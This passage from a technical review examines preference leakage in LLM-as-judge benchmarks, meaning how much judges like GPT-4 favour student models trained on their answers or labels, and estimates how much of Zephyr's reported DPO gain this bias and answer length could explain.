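Gemini favoured its students in every comparison, by an average of about 18 points relative to the uninvolved judge. The average was about 1 point for GPT-4o and about 0 for Llama. On Arena-Hard, with ties counted as half a win, the averages were 14 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT-4o and 0 for Llama. Li and colleagues reach the same ranking from the human labels and suggest that Gemini may have a more distinctive style, which would give its students more to learn.

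So most of the measured leakage comes from one judge, and it isn't the one from OpenAI.

There are too few human labels to conclude much about GPT-4o. If a judge and the annotators disagreed on 30 of the 100 pairs, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 11 points. Gemini's difference of 18.9 points is well above that, but GPT-4o's 5 or 6 points fall within it. Li and colleagues later collected human-labelled pairs involving GPT-4's students, but used them to test ways of correcting the bias.

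### Why GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage

Li and colleagues explain the low scores for GPT-4o and Llama by arguing that GPT-4o favours Llama's style, and that Llama's students inherit this advantage. As evidence, they report that GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 to a group of other models in 79.5% of MT-Bench comparisons, while people preferred it in 73.6%. The difference is small and involves older versions of both models.

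Their own win rates support the explanation better. When Llama's student faced Gemini's, GPT-4o gave it a win rate of 43.1% with Mistral as the base model and 50.1% with Qwen. The Llama judge gave its own student only 39.5% and 42.9%.

The judges may also share a taste that the leakage score can't detect. People gave GPT-4o's student 62.0% against Llama's student, while GPT-4o gave it 67.8%, Llama 72.1% and Gemini 76.2%. All three judges rated it higher than people did, GPT-4o by the smallest margin. If the gap is more than noise, GPT-4o's student satisfies a taste the judges share, and a leakage score near zero would mean only that the two judges agree, though both could be wrong.

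Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the experiment. Averaged over both benchmarks, the pair of GPT-4o and Claude scored 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen students, so leakage does not require Gemini. The pair of Llama and Claude scored −3.5% with Mistral students and 0.9% with Qwen students. The paper does not report separate win rates for these pairs, so it is unclear whether the positive scores came from GPT-4o or Claude.

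### How closely related the writer and judge have to be

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The scores are averages of AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with ties left out as before.

| Relation between the judge and the student's data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the SFT answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
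| A student of the judge wrote them, for new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge labeled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge wrote four examples for the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the data for a new Mistral student, which GPT-4o then judged. The score hardly fell, so a judge's bias towards its students can pass through an intermediate model. A developer who trains on text from one of GPT-4o's students, rather than from GPT-4o itself, may still produce a model that GPT-4o favours.

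The scores for related models were much lower. In the same-series comparison, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series comparison used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data.

Weaker judging could also explain part of this result. A judge that often guesses gives every student a win rate near 50%, so the win rates from two such judges will be close even if their preferences differ. The test would be more convincing with an older writer and a newer judge, which Zephyr's recipe also uses.

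### Writing answers compared with labeling them

The SFT and DPO experiments in the table also differ in the judge's earlier role. In the SFT experiment, the judge had written the training data. For DPO, Li and colleagues first trained a student on answers written by people, then collected two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini label the better one, so the judge had been the labeler.

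On its face, the result suggests that overlap between labeler and judge matters much less than overlap between writer and judge. Li and colleagues relate this result to earlier work in which models trained on pairs memorised less than models trained with SFT.

However, the score can only reflect preferences that the two labelers don't share. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini pick the same answer in 80% of the pairs. Their students then get identical labels for 80% of their training data, and both learn the preferences the labelers share. If both labelers overrate long answers, both students will write longer answers, both judges will reward them, and the score will stay at zero.

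A comparison with a student trained on human labels would show this shared part. Without that comparison, the 5.2% figure is weak evidence that a labeler can safely act as the judge.

### Data share, student size and type of question

Developers often mix one model's answers with data from other sources. Li and colleagues kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the judge's 30,000 answers and replaced the rest with answers written by people or with UltraFeedback's original answers, which came from many models. The score rose with the judge's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

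In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues argued that larger students leak more, because Qwen-2.5-14B had higher scores than Mistral-7B, and suggested that larger models are better at learning hidden patterns in the data. But these two models differ in more than size. For the final version, they tested 13 students from three series and concluded instead that smaller ones generally leak more.

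The newer data support this only loosely. Scores fell from 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 student to 23.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and from 31.8% for the smallest Qwen 3 student to 25.6% for the largest. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the 3-billion-parameter student scored highest. Rewording a prompt changed one Arena-Hard score by ten points, which is more than most of these differences, so size seems to matter little within this range.

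The type of question made a larger difference:

| Type of question | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% |
| Business | 16.5% |
| Daily life | 17.2% |
| Science | 17.3% |
| Writing | 21.0% |
| Other | 23.8% |
| Programming | 31.4% |

Mathematics has the lowest score, as expected if leakage depends on style, because a definite answer leaves less room for taste. Programming has the highest, which is harder to explain. Li and colleagues class it as subjective because a task can have many good solutions. The judges also had to assess code by reading it, so the layout and surrounding explanation may have influenced them more than whether the program works.

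### What the students pick up

Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text, so Li and colleagues tested whether judges recognise their students' answers. They told each judge that it had produced a student's training data and asked which of two answers came from that student. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges also did poorly when they saw one answer at a time.

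Llama is wrong 70% of the time, more often than it would be by guessing, so it is responding to some real difference between the answers and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

BERT, a small language model from 2018, did much better than the judges after training on 80% of the students' answers. It identified which of the three students wrote each remaining answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The comparison with the judges is uneven because BERT had thousands of labeled examples and they had none. Still, its accuracy shows that the writers leave clear traces in their students' text.

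These traces can affect a judge's verdict even if the judge does not identify their source. If judges favour text that is predictable to them, as Wataoka and colleagues found for several open models, a student's answers would benefit from resembling the judge's own.

The traces can be even clearer in other kinds of text. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines a dataset in which seven systems describe people's emotions and labels mark the better of two descriptions. A simple classifier based on word frequencies identified the system behind a description with 99.5% accuracy. Predicting the preferred description only from which two systems wrote the pair scored 65.5, close to the 66.5 of a judge model fine-tuned for the task. Predicting it from length alone scored 56.1. Some of the systems may write better descriptions, but a judge trained on such labels could still learn to reward a system's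 style without assessing the content.

Li and colleagues tested which traces matter by having Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
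| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Rewriting the style or the format roughly halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, but reduced it by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Surface features therefore explain a good part of the leakage for the first pair and less for the second.

It is less clear which feature is responsible. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the three reductions add up to 22.5 points, more than the original score of 17.5, so the effects of the rewrites must overlap. Rewriting by Qwen also gives both answers some of Qwen's style, whichever feature it is meant to remove. A control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without removing a specific feature would have helped.

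### Evidence from outside the experiment

Li and colleagues looked for leakage on a public leaderboard by comparing AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. Three Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher.

This evidence is very weak. An average of 1.33 places is only four places in total across three models, in a list of 41. Li and colleagues don't report how much the ranks of unrelated models typically differ between the two leaderboards. They also counted only the Vicuna models as students, although the list includes a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels.

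DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent leakage in an independent test, reported in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 dialogues in which a coach gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these dialogues. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then rated the models' answers to 200 other scenarios on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

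If Claude favours models that learned from Claude, its ratings of them should rise relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the amount of training data grows. Of the 14 comparisons, covering seven qualities for each of two models, three clearly changed in the expected direction, six clearly changed in the opposite direction, and five were inconclusive. No quality changed as expected in both models. For example, Claude's ratings for correctness rose by 0.109 relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's for the Qwen model but fell by 0.053 for the Granite model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

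The test could easily have missed a real effect. Both models had learned from Claude, and even the smallest training set may have been enough to teach them Claude's style. Zheng and colleagues had found that a small dataset can do this. If the models already had the full advantage after 1,000 dialogues, more data would not have increased it.

Technical problems also affected some ratings. The Qwen model trained on all the data stopped partway through 11 of its 200 answers, and Claude marked such answers down for failing to follow instructions far more than GPT-6.1 Sol did.

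DeShong and colleagues also used three other judges, which allow a rough check that does not depend on the amount of training data. For both models, Claude's average correctness rating was the third highest among the five judges. Claude was therefore not unusually generous to the models that had learned from its predecessor, although Li and colleagues had also found only modest leakage between different models of one series.

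Nahhas and colleagues assumed leakage would occur, so they trained ranking models on one judge's scores for children's stories and evaluated them with a judge from a different family. Because this design avoids overlap between the two judges, it can't show how much that overlap would have changed the results.

### Tracing a student's teacher

Evaluators can look for preference leakage only if they know where a student's training data came from, and most developers do not disclose this. Several groups have tried to identify the writer, which they call the teacher, from the student's behaviour.

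In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a fixed list of candidates, using only the models' output. Counting the short runs of words a student shares with each candidate was unreliable. Sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun, worked better, because students tend to prefer the same sequences as their teachers. Students seem to pick up sentence patterns more reliably than exact phrases. This fits the rewriting experiment, in which changing the wording reduced leakage less than changing the style or format.

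The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) compares the student's outputs with those of each candidate teacher on specially constructed inputs and picks the candidate that matches best. It favours inputs on which the student is very confident, since student and teacher may both have overfitted to them.

Two models can resemble each other without one having taught the other, for instance because they trained on similar web pages. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by using the student's base model as a reference. If the base model already resembled a candidate teacher before chat training, the resemblance is weak evidence of which model wrote the chat data.

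The method's developers needed to test it on teachers and students with no earlier connection, which were hard to find. They suspected that most leading models had already learned from each other, so they mostly paired models from different American companies, whose terms of use restrict training on one another's output. If the developers are right, a judge from another company may still be related to the student, and even the uninvolved judges in Li and colleagues' experiment may not have been fully neutral.

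These methods all compare a student's text with the text of possible writers. A labeler is much harder to trace because it chooses between answers that other models wrote and may not write any text itself.

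## How much of the reported gains the overlap explains

The suspicion that role overlap inflated the scores of Zephyr and similar models rests on three claims:

1. GPT-4 rewards certain kinds of text more than their quality warrants.
2. Training on OpenAI models' answers or on GPT-4's labels moved the students towards such text.
3. This shift accounts for a large share of the reported gains.

The argument needs all three claims to be true. GPT-4 could have strong preferences that the student models never learned, or the students could have learned them and still gained far more from writing better answers. The third claim is the hardest to test, and the published data for Zephyr allow only a rough estimate.

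### Zephyr's scores stage by stage

Tunstall and colleagues named GPT-4's bias towards models distilled from it as part of their study's main limitation, but did not estimate how much this bias had helped Zephyr. They did publish an ablation, an experiment that leaves out or replaces one training step at a time.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one epoch of DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
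| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 6.86 | 92.66% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 89.37% |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.28% |

The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

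After SFT alone, the student won about 690 of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons, and DPO added about 40 more wins. The overlap could have affected both results, since GPT-3.5-turbo's text may have raised the SFT score and GPT-4's labels may have inflated the gain from DPO.

Almost all of the AlpacaEval gain from DPO came after the first epoch, which added only 0.4 points, far less than the margin of error. The next two epochs added 4.5. By the end of the first epoch, the student already ranked the training pairs almost perfectly. Tunstall and colleagues took this as a sign of strong overfitting and were surprised that the scores kept rising. Further training may have exaggerated features that GPT-4 likes, or it may have made good habits more consistent. The MT-Bench results fit the first explanation less well, since about half of the gain on that benchmark came in the first epoch.

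Further SFT on the answers that GPT-4 had rated highest lowered both scores. If GPT-4 gave higher scores to anything that resembled those answers, training on them should have helped. The gain from DPO therefore seems to depend on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

Still, this result does not rule out a bonus for OpenAI's style. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all the UltraChat answers, while OpenAI's models wrote at most 43% of UltraFeedback's chosen ones. The extra SFT therefore moved the student away from OpenAI's style. A judge that favours this style would have marked the student down, but an unbiased judge would have done the same if the new answers were worse on average.

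GPT-4's labels alone could not produce a good score. Without SFT, the student never learned the conversation format and kept printing turn markers after its answers.

Zephyr beat Llama-2-Chat-70B, which Meta trained on human feedback, on MT-Bench but lost to it on AlpacaEval by a margin that could be due to chance. If the judge very strongly favored models trained on data from OpenAI's models, Zephyr should have won on both. But the Llama model is ten times as big, so a weaker bias could have narrowed a real gap on AlpacaEval and reversed one on MT-Bench.

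Zephyr also scored slightly above GPT-3.5-turbo on AlpacaEval, although GPT-3.5-turbo had written Zephyr's SFT data and did clearly better on MT-Bench. Xwin-LM-70B, another open model, was level with GPT-4 at 95.57%. Because AlpacaEval compared each model with text-davinci-003, it had little room left to separate good models. Tunstall and colleagues warned that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent real use.

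### GPT-4's tastes compared with people's

GPT-4 and people both tend to prefer longer answers and answers with lists. PyPI's *alpaca eval*, the documentation page for the benchmark's software, reports that GPT-4 preferred the longer answer in 68% of cases and the answer with a list in 69%. The figures were 64% and 61% for crowdworkers, and 62% and 58% for Claude. GPT-4's preference was therefore stronger than the crowdworkers' by 4 percentage points for length and 8 for lists.

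How biased GPT-4 is depends on the standard it is compared with. The benchmark's maintainers suspect that the human figures reflect how they collected annotations more than what people want. If so, the 4 and 8 points understate how far GPT-4 departs from real quality. Judged by crowdworkers' votes, though, most of GPT-4's preference for length is legitimate.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects GPT-4's judgments mostly because longer answers usually contain more information. They had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers with more information won more often, but pasting the same answer three times in a row or padding it with broad, unrelated detail brought the win rate below 50%.

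The wording of the question matters too. HELM Instruct (Zhang et al.) asked about each quality separately, and GPT-4 and Claude rated answers lower for conciseness than people did. A judge that marks answers down for wordiness when asked about it may still choose the wordier answer when asked which is better overall.

The AlpacaEval documentation is mixed on the bias that Tunstall and colleagues feared. One passage reports that judges tend to prefer models similar to themselves, probably because of shared training data. Another plays down the problem because fine-tuning on a judge's output seems to affect the win rate less than length does. It adds that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked a selection of models in exactly the same order.

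The three judges ranked the models in the same order, so a very large bonus from any one judge is unlikely, at least for those models. A bonus of a few points is still possible, since it could leave the order unchanged, and so is a preference that all three judges share.

### What DPO did to the students' answers

DPO on UltraFeedback made students' answers longer. Hu and colleagues measured answer length for the three sizes of Tulu 2 before and after DPO. The average grew from 204 to 283 words for the 7B model, from 193 to 277 for the 13B model and from 184 to 267 for the 70B model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) repeated the DPO step on the 13B model and found that answers became 40–45% longer, and that their length increased as training continued.

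Some of this growth may come from the DPO algorithm or from the answers in the pool, whoever labels them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained one student without a labeler, marking the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, and another on preferences labeled by GPT-4o. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval's prompts, so the labeler's preferences do seem to affect the student.

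Two examples that Tunstall and colleagues selected show how answers can improve and get longer at the same time. In one, the prompt describes a startup that invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second, and asks for the total. The SFT model answered $16,000. After DPO, the model worked through both years and correctly answered $12,000.

The follow-up question asked for the investment in the third year, at half the previous amount. The SFT model's answer was $8,000. The DPO model gave the right figure, $2,000, but added an unrequested total for all three years, which it gave as $12,000 instead of $14,000. A judge should clearly prefer the DPO model's answers here, although their longer format created room for a new error.

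These studies measured the shift only for length. Student models may also have moved towards GPT-4's preferences in tone, structure or caution.

### GPT-4's answers compared with GPT-4's labels

If the gain from DPO came mainly from GPT-4's peculiar taste, training on its labels should help even a student that has already learned from good answers. Sharma and colleagues tested nearly this case. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and trained base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. Their version of the usual recipe had four steps:

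1. GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts served as SFT data.
2. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired GPT-3.5's answer with one from the SFT model, and GPT-4 labeled the better of the two.
3. DPO trained the student on these pairs.
4. GPT-4 judged the student's answers against text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval.

They compared the result with SFT on all the prompts, using answers from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They also ran the full recipe with GPT-4 as writer, labeler and judge.

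| Training | Overlap with the GPT-4 judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers | Related writer | Starting point |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, then DPO on GPT-4's labels | Related writer, same labeler | Often more than 10 points higher |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | Same writer | As good as DPO on GPT-4's labels, or better |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers, then DPO on GPT-4's labels | Same writer, same labeler | Little or no further gain |

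Llama 7B was an exception and gained much less from GPT-4's labels. The overall pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the preference step helped almost entirely because the labeler was a stronger model than the writer. Training on GPT-3.5's answers had limited the student models, and GPT-4's labels made up for it. Zephyr was trained with the same mismatch, so by this account much of its gain from DPO comes from better supervision that its earlier training lacked.

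They explain the result with a bandit problem, a simple model in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with its own reward. There are 100 actions, sorted from worst to best. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th. One learner imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, with labels that always follow the true reward. From these labels it estimates a reward r̂(a) for each action a, and then changes the student's original probabilities π_s to

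$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_s(a)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(a)/\beta\big), \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

If one action's estimated reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7. But an action that the student almost never tries starts with a tiny probability, and the pairs contain little information about its reward. The second learner improves on the student but stays well below the imitator. The labels here are perfect and there is no biased judge, so SFT on a stronger model's answers can win without any circularity.

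The bandit fits the results with GPT-4 as the writer less well than it fits the other half. In the real experiment, every pair contained an answer from the writer, so these pairs included many strong answers, but DPO still added almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the base models may have had little capacity left to improve.

Preference leakage could also explain the results in the table. GPT-4 judged every student, and a student trained on GPT-4's answers produced text much like the judge's own. Leakage would therefore produce a high score for SFT on GPT-4's answers and leave little room for GPT-4's labels to improve it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, leakage was much stronger when the judge had written the answers than when it had labeled preferences.

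Using different models as labeler and judge could show whether the gains come from better text or from text that is familiar to the judge, but the version of the study published at NeurIPS always uses the same model for both. The runs with Claude replaced GPT-4 in both roles, so they show that the pattern isn't unique to GPT-4 but not which explanation is right. A decisive test would have Claude judge the students trained on GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 judge the students trained on Claude's.

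In later measurements on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o never favoured its own students by more than 6 points relative to an uninvolved judge. If GPT-4 behaved similarly in 2023, familiarity alone is unlikely to explain an advantage of more than 10 points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, so GPT-4's text was probably better. The comparison between GPT-4's answers and GPT-4's labels is less certain because the results were much closer, and a few points of leakage could decide it.

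Two further experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on a judge's labels does not reliably lead to a high score from that judge. In one, they swapped the preference data of two student models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs built from its own answers and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. GPT-4 labeled all of these pairs and judged both students, yet changing the base model shifted the win rate by more than 20 points, while changing the pairs shifted it by less than 3.

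In the other, they replaced DPO with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. A reward model learned to predict GPT-4's labels with 84% accuracy, but PPO raised Mistral's win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. Sharma and colleagues suspect that PPO did worse because their computing budget was limited. The gap may also arise because DPO trained the student directly on GPT-3.5's answers to the other 90% of the prompts, while PPO used only the student's own answers. If so, some of DPO's gain may come from training on more of the writer's text rather than from the labeler's preferences.

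### How much of the gain is length

Length is the only preference whose share of the gain researchers have estimated. Hu and colleagues built a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer of similar length, instead of the usual fixed reference answer. They then measured how much DPO had raised Tulu 2's score, using a newer version of GPT-4 both to judge the answers and to write the ones used for comparison.

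| Tulu 2 model | Win rate before and after DPO, fixed opponent | Win rate before and after DPO, matched length | Gain, fixed opponent | Gain, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60% → 8.33% | 5.84% → 9.04% | 4.73 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 4.35% → 10.82% | 8.07% → 13.17% | 6.47 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 7.34% → 15.67% | 10.94% → 17.90% | 8.33 | 6.96 |

Matching lengths removed 32%, 21% and 16% of the gain. These percentages probably understate the effect, because matching also raised the starting scores, and a model gains points more easily from 6% than from 4%. Comparing odds (wins per loss) is fairer. DPO multiplied the odds by 2.3 to 2.7 with the fixed opponent, but by only 1.6 to 1.8 with matched lengths. On a logarithmic scale, length accounts for 47%, 44% and 33% of the gain.

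Between a sixth and almost half of the gain therefore came from longer answers, depending on the model and the scale. The rest remained when length no longer gave an advantage. Tulu 2 is closely comparable to Zephyr here because both were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback.

Longer answers may also be better. Hu and colleagues had people compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote under three other instructions. The table gives the win rates of the new answers.

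| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In this study, moving from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points with human judges and by 50 with GPT-4, so GPT-4's verdicts depended on length no more than people's did. If people's votes define quality, most of the gain from length is not inflation.

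AlpacaEval's length control gives a much smaller range because it removes length from the score whether or not people value it. Dubois and colleagues fit the judge's preference for model m over the opponent b on prompt x with a logistic regression:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

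Here ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of their difference, and γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt. The remaining symbols are fitted weights. Because tanh flattens out, an answer two standard deviations longer than the other gets only about a quarter more credit for length than an answer one standard deviation longer. To correct the score, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win rates.

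The correction changed the leaderboard in the direction expected from the inflation argument. Open models trained on preferences lost the most places, which Dubois and colleagues regard as consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. For example, a version of Yi-34B-Chat fell from 31.2% to 28.8% and lost eight places. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, whose answers were shorter, rose from 26.5% to 36.6%.

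The corrected ranking also matched human votes better. Its correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance. In the human votes that Hu and colleagues collected, however, length control moved the scores away from people's. Both results could be true, because a correction can put different models in a better order and still give an inaccurate estimate of how much people value a detailed answer from one model.

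Length control also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) asked a single student model for answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Length control also doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), which still uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure, Gemma-2-9B after ordinary DPO beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 70.4% of the time, and 66.9% after length control. Either a nine-billion-parameter model had learned to answer these prompts better than GPT-4 Turbo, or the judge was rewarding something other than quality and length.

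Other evidence also suggests that DPO's gains do not depend on length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained the small model Phi-2 on UltraFeedback pairs chosen the same way as Zephyr's. Adding a length penalty shortened the model's answers and slightly raised its MT-Bench score.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did unexpectedly badly on the length-controlled AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o's labels making the answers longer, which the length correction then penalised. Labels from the judge's own family therefore brought no visible advantage over labels based on model size once length was controlled for. If GPT-4o's labels had also taught the student a strong preference for something other than length, it should have shown up in this score.

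### Evidence from people and fixed answers

The best test of Zephyr's gain would be human votes on its answers before and after DPO, but Tunstall and colleagues collected none. An Arena rating for the finished model combines the effects of the base model, SFT and DPO, so comparing it with Llama-2-Chat-70B's rating would not show which step was responsible for any difference.

People have evaluated some models related to Zephyr. UltraLM-13B-PPO did nearly as well with human judges as with GPT-4, and in AlpacaFarm, training on GPT-4's preferences also raised a student model's win rate with human judges. In both cases, people also recognized much of the quality that GPT-4 rated highly, so its labels taught the models more than preferences peculiar to GPT-4.

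Scores on tests with fixed answers don't depend on the judge's preferences. Besides MMLU and TruthfulQA, Tunstall and colleagues reported scores on two more multiple-choice tests: ARC, which covers school science, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 62.0 | 84.5 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
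| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 54.5 | 75.6 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 62.1 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 67.3 | 87.3 | 69.8 | 44.9 |

The table can't support Tunstall and colleagues' conclusion that DPO improves performance on academic tasks, because it has no row for the student after SFT alone. Mistral-Instruct shares Zephyr's base model but was fine-tuned on different data, so its lower scores could reflect worse SFT.

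Of the four multiple-choice tests, Zephyr beats Llama-2-Chat-70B only on TruthfulQA, and UltraFeedback contains prompts from that test. The Llama model leads by 3 to 8 points on the other three. Zephyr's win over it on MT-Bench could reflect better conversation, which multiple-choice questions do not measure, but given these scores it isn't a sign that Zephyr knows more. Even on MT-Bench, Zephyr was much weaker in maths and coding than the proprietary models it rivalled in other categories.

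Tulu 2 provides the missing comparison between SFT and DPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* reports that DPO on UltraFeedback improved the 13B model on every test, including five that measure accuracy. Some of the improvement from DPO therefore does not depend on a model judging the answers.

### A rough bound for Zephyr

Li and colleagues' leakage scores give a sense of how large the judge-specific part of Zephyr's score could be. Two of them match its recipe most closely. The score was 5.2% when the judge had labeled preferences for DPO, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr. It was 2.8% when a model from a different series of the judge's family had written the SFT answers, as GPT-3.5-turbo did. Applying them to Zephyr requires several assumptions:

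- In 2023, GPT-4 favoured its students as much as GPT-4o and Gemini later favoured theirs.
- The whole gap between the two judges is a bonus from GPT-4, so a score of 5.2% would raise a deserved win rate of 50% to 55.2%.
- The bonus multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent.
- DPO passed on the labeler's taste as strongly in Zephyr's training as in the leakage experiment.
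- The bonus for GPT-3.5-turbo's style is equally large before and after DPO.

A rise from 50% to 55.2% multiplies the odds of winning by 1.23. After SFT, Zephyr's predecessor won 85.65% of its comparisons, or 5.97 wins per loss. Multiplying by 1.23 gives about 7.35 wins per loss, a win rate of 88.0%. The bonus would then account for 2.4 of the 4.95 percentage points that DPO added, or roughly half.

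This estimate is probably high in one respect. When Li and colleagues tested SFT students on AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o caused only about 31% of the gap between itself and Gemini. If the share is the same for DPO, GPT-4's bonus is 1.6 points at a win rate of 50% and 0.8 points at Zephyr's level, about a sixth of the gain. The 5.2% also includes Arena-Hard results that leave out ties, and leaving them out increased most of the published SFT scores on that benchmark.

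The 2.8% bonus for the writer raises the scores both before and after DPO, so it cancels out of the gain from DPO. Removing it would lower Zephyr's 90.6% to 89.6%. Removing the full bonus for the labels as well would lower it to 87.5%, still 16 points above the 71.1% that Mistral 7B reached after DPO in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, though that model was trained on different data. The leakage experiment measured win rates, so there is no comparable way to correct Zephyr's MT-Bench score.

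The most serious way the bound can fail is that a leakage score leaves out any preference the two judges share, such as one for longer answers. For Tulu 2, length alone explained between a sixth and almost half of the gain. If users do not value the extra text, leaving out that share could miss most of the inflation. But adding it to the bonus could count part of it twice, because GPT-4's labels may favour its students partly through length.

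The conversion through odds is another weak point, because subtracting 5.2 points directly would remove the whole gain of 4.95. The conversion is more plausible near the top of the scale, where few losses remain to turn into wins, but nobody has tested whether leakage follows this rule. Zephyr's three epochs on the same pairs may also have fitted it more closely to GPT-4's preferences than the leakage experiment fitted its student models.

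The figure for the writer may be too low because it comes from weak, older judges. Using the 8.9% that Li and colleagues measured within a single model series would lower Zephyr's level by about 3.5 points instead of 1.

The gain is also uncertain. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the 4.95-point gain could really be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, so a bonus of 2.4 points could explain all of it or less than a third.

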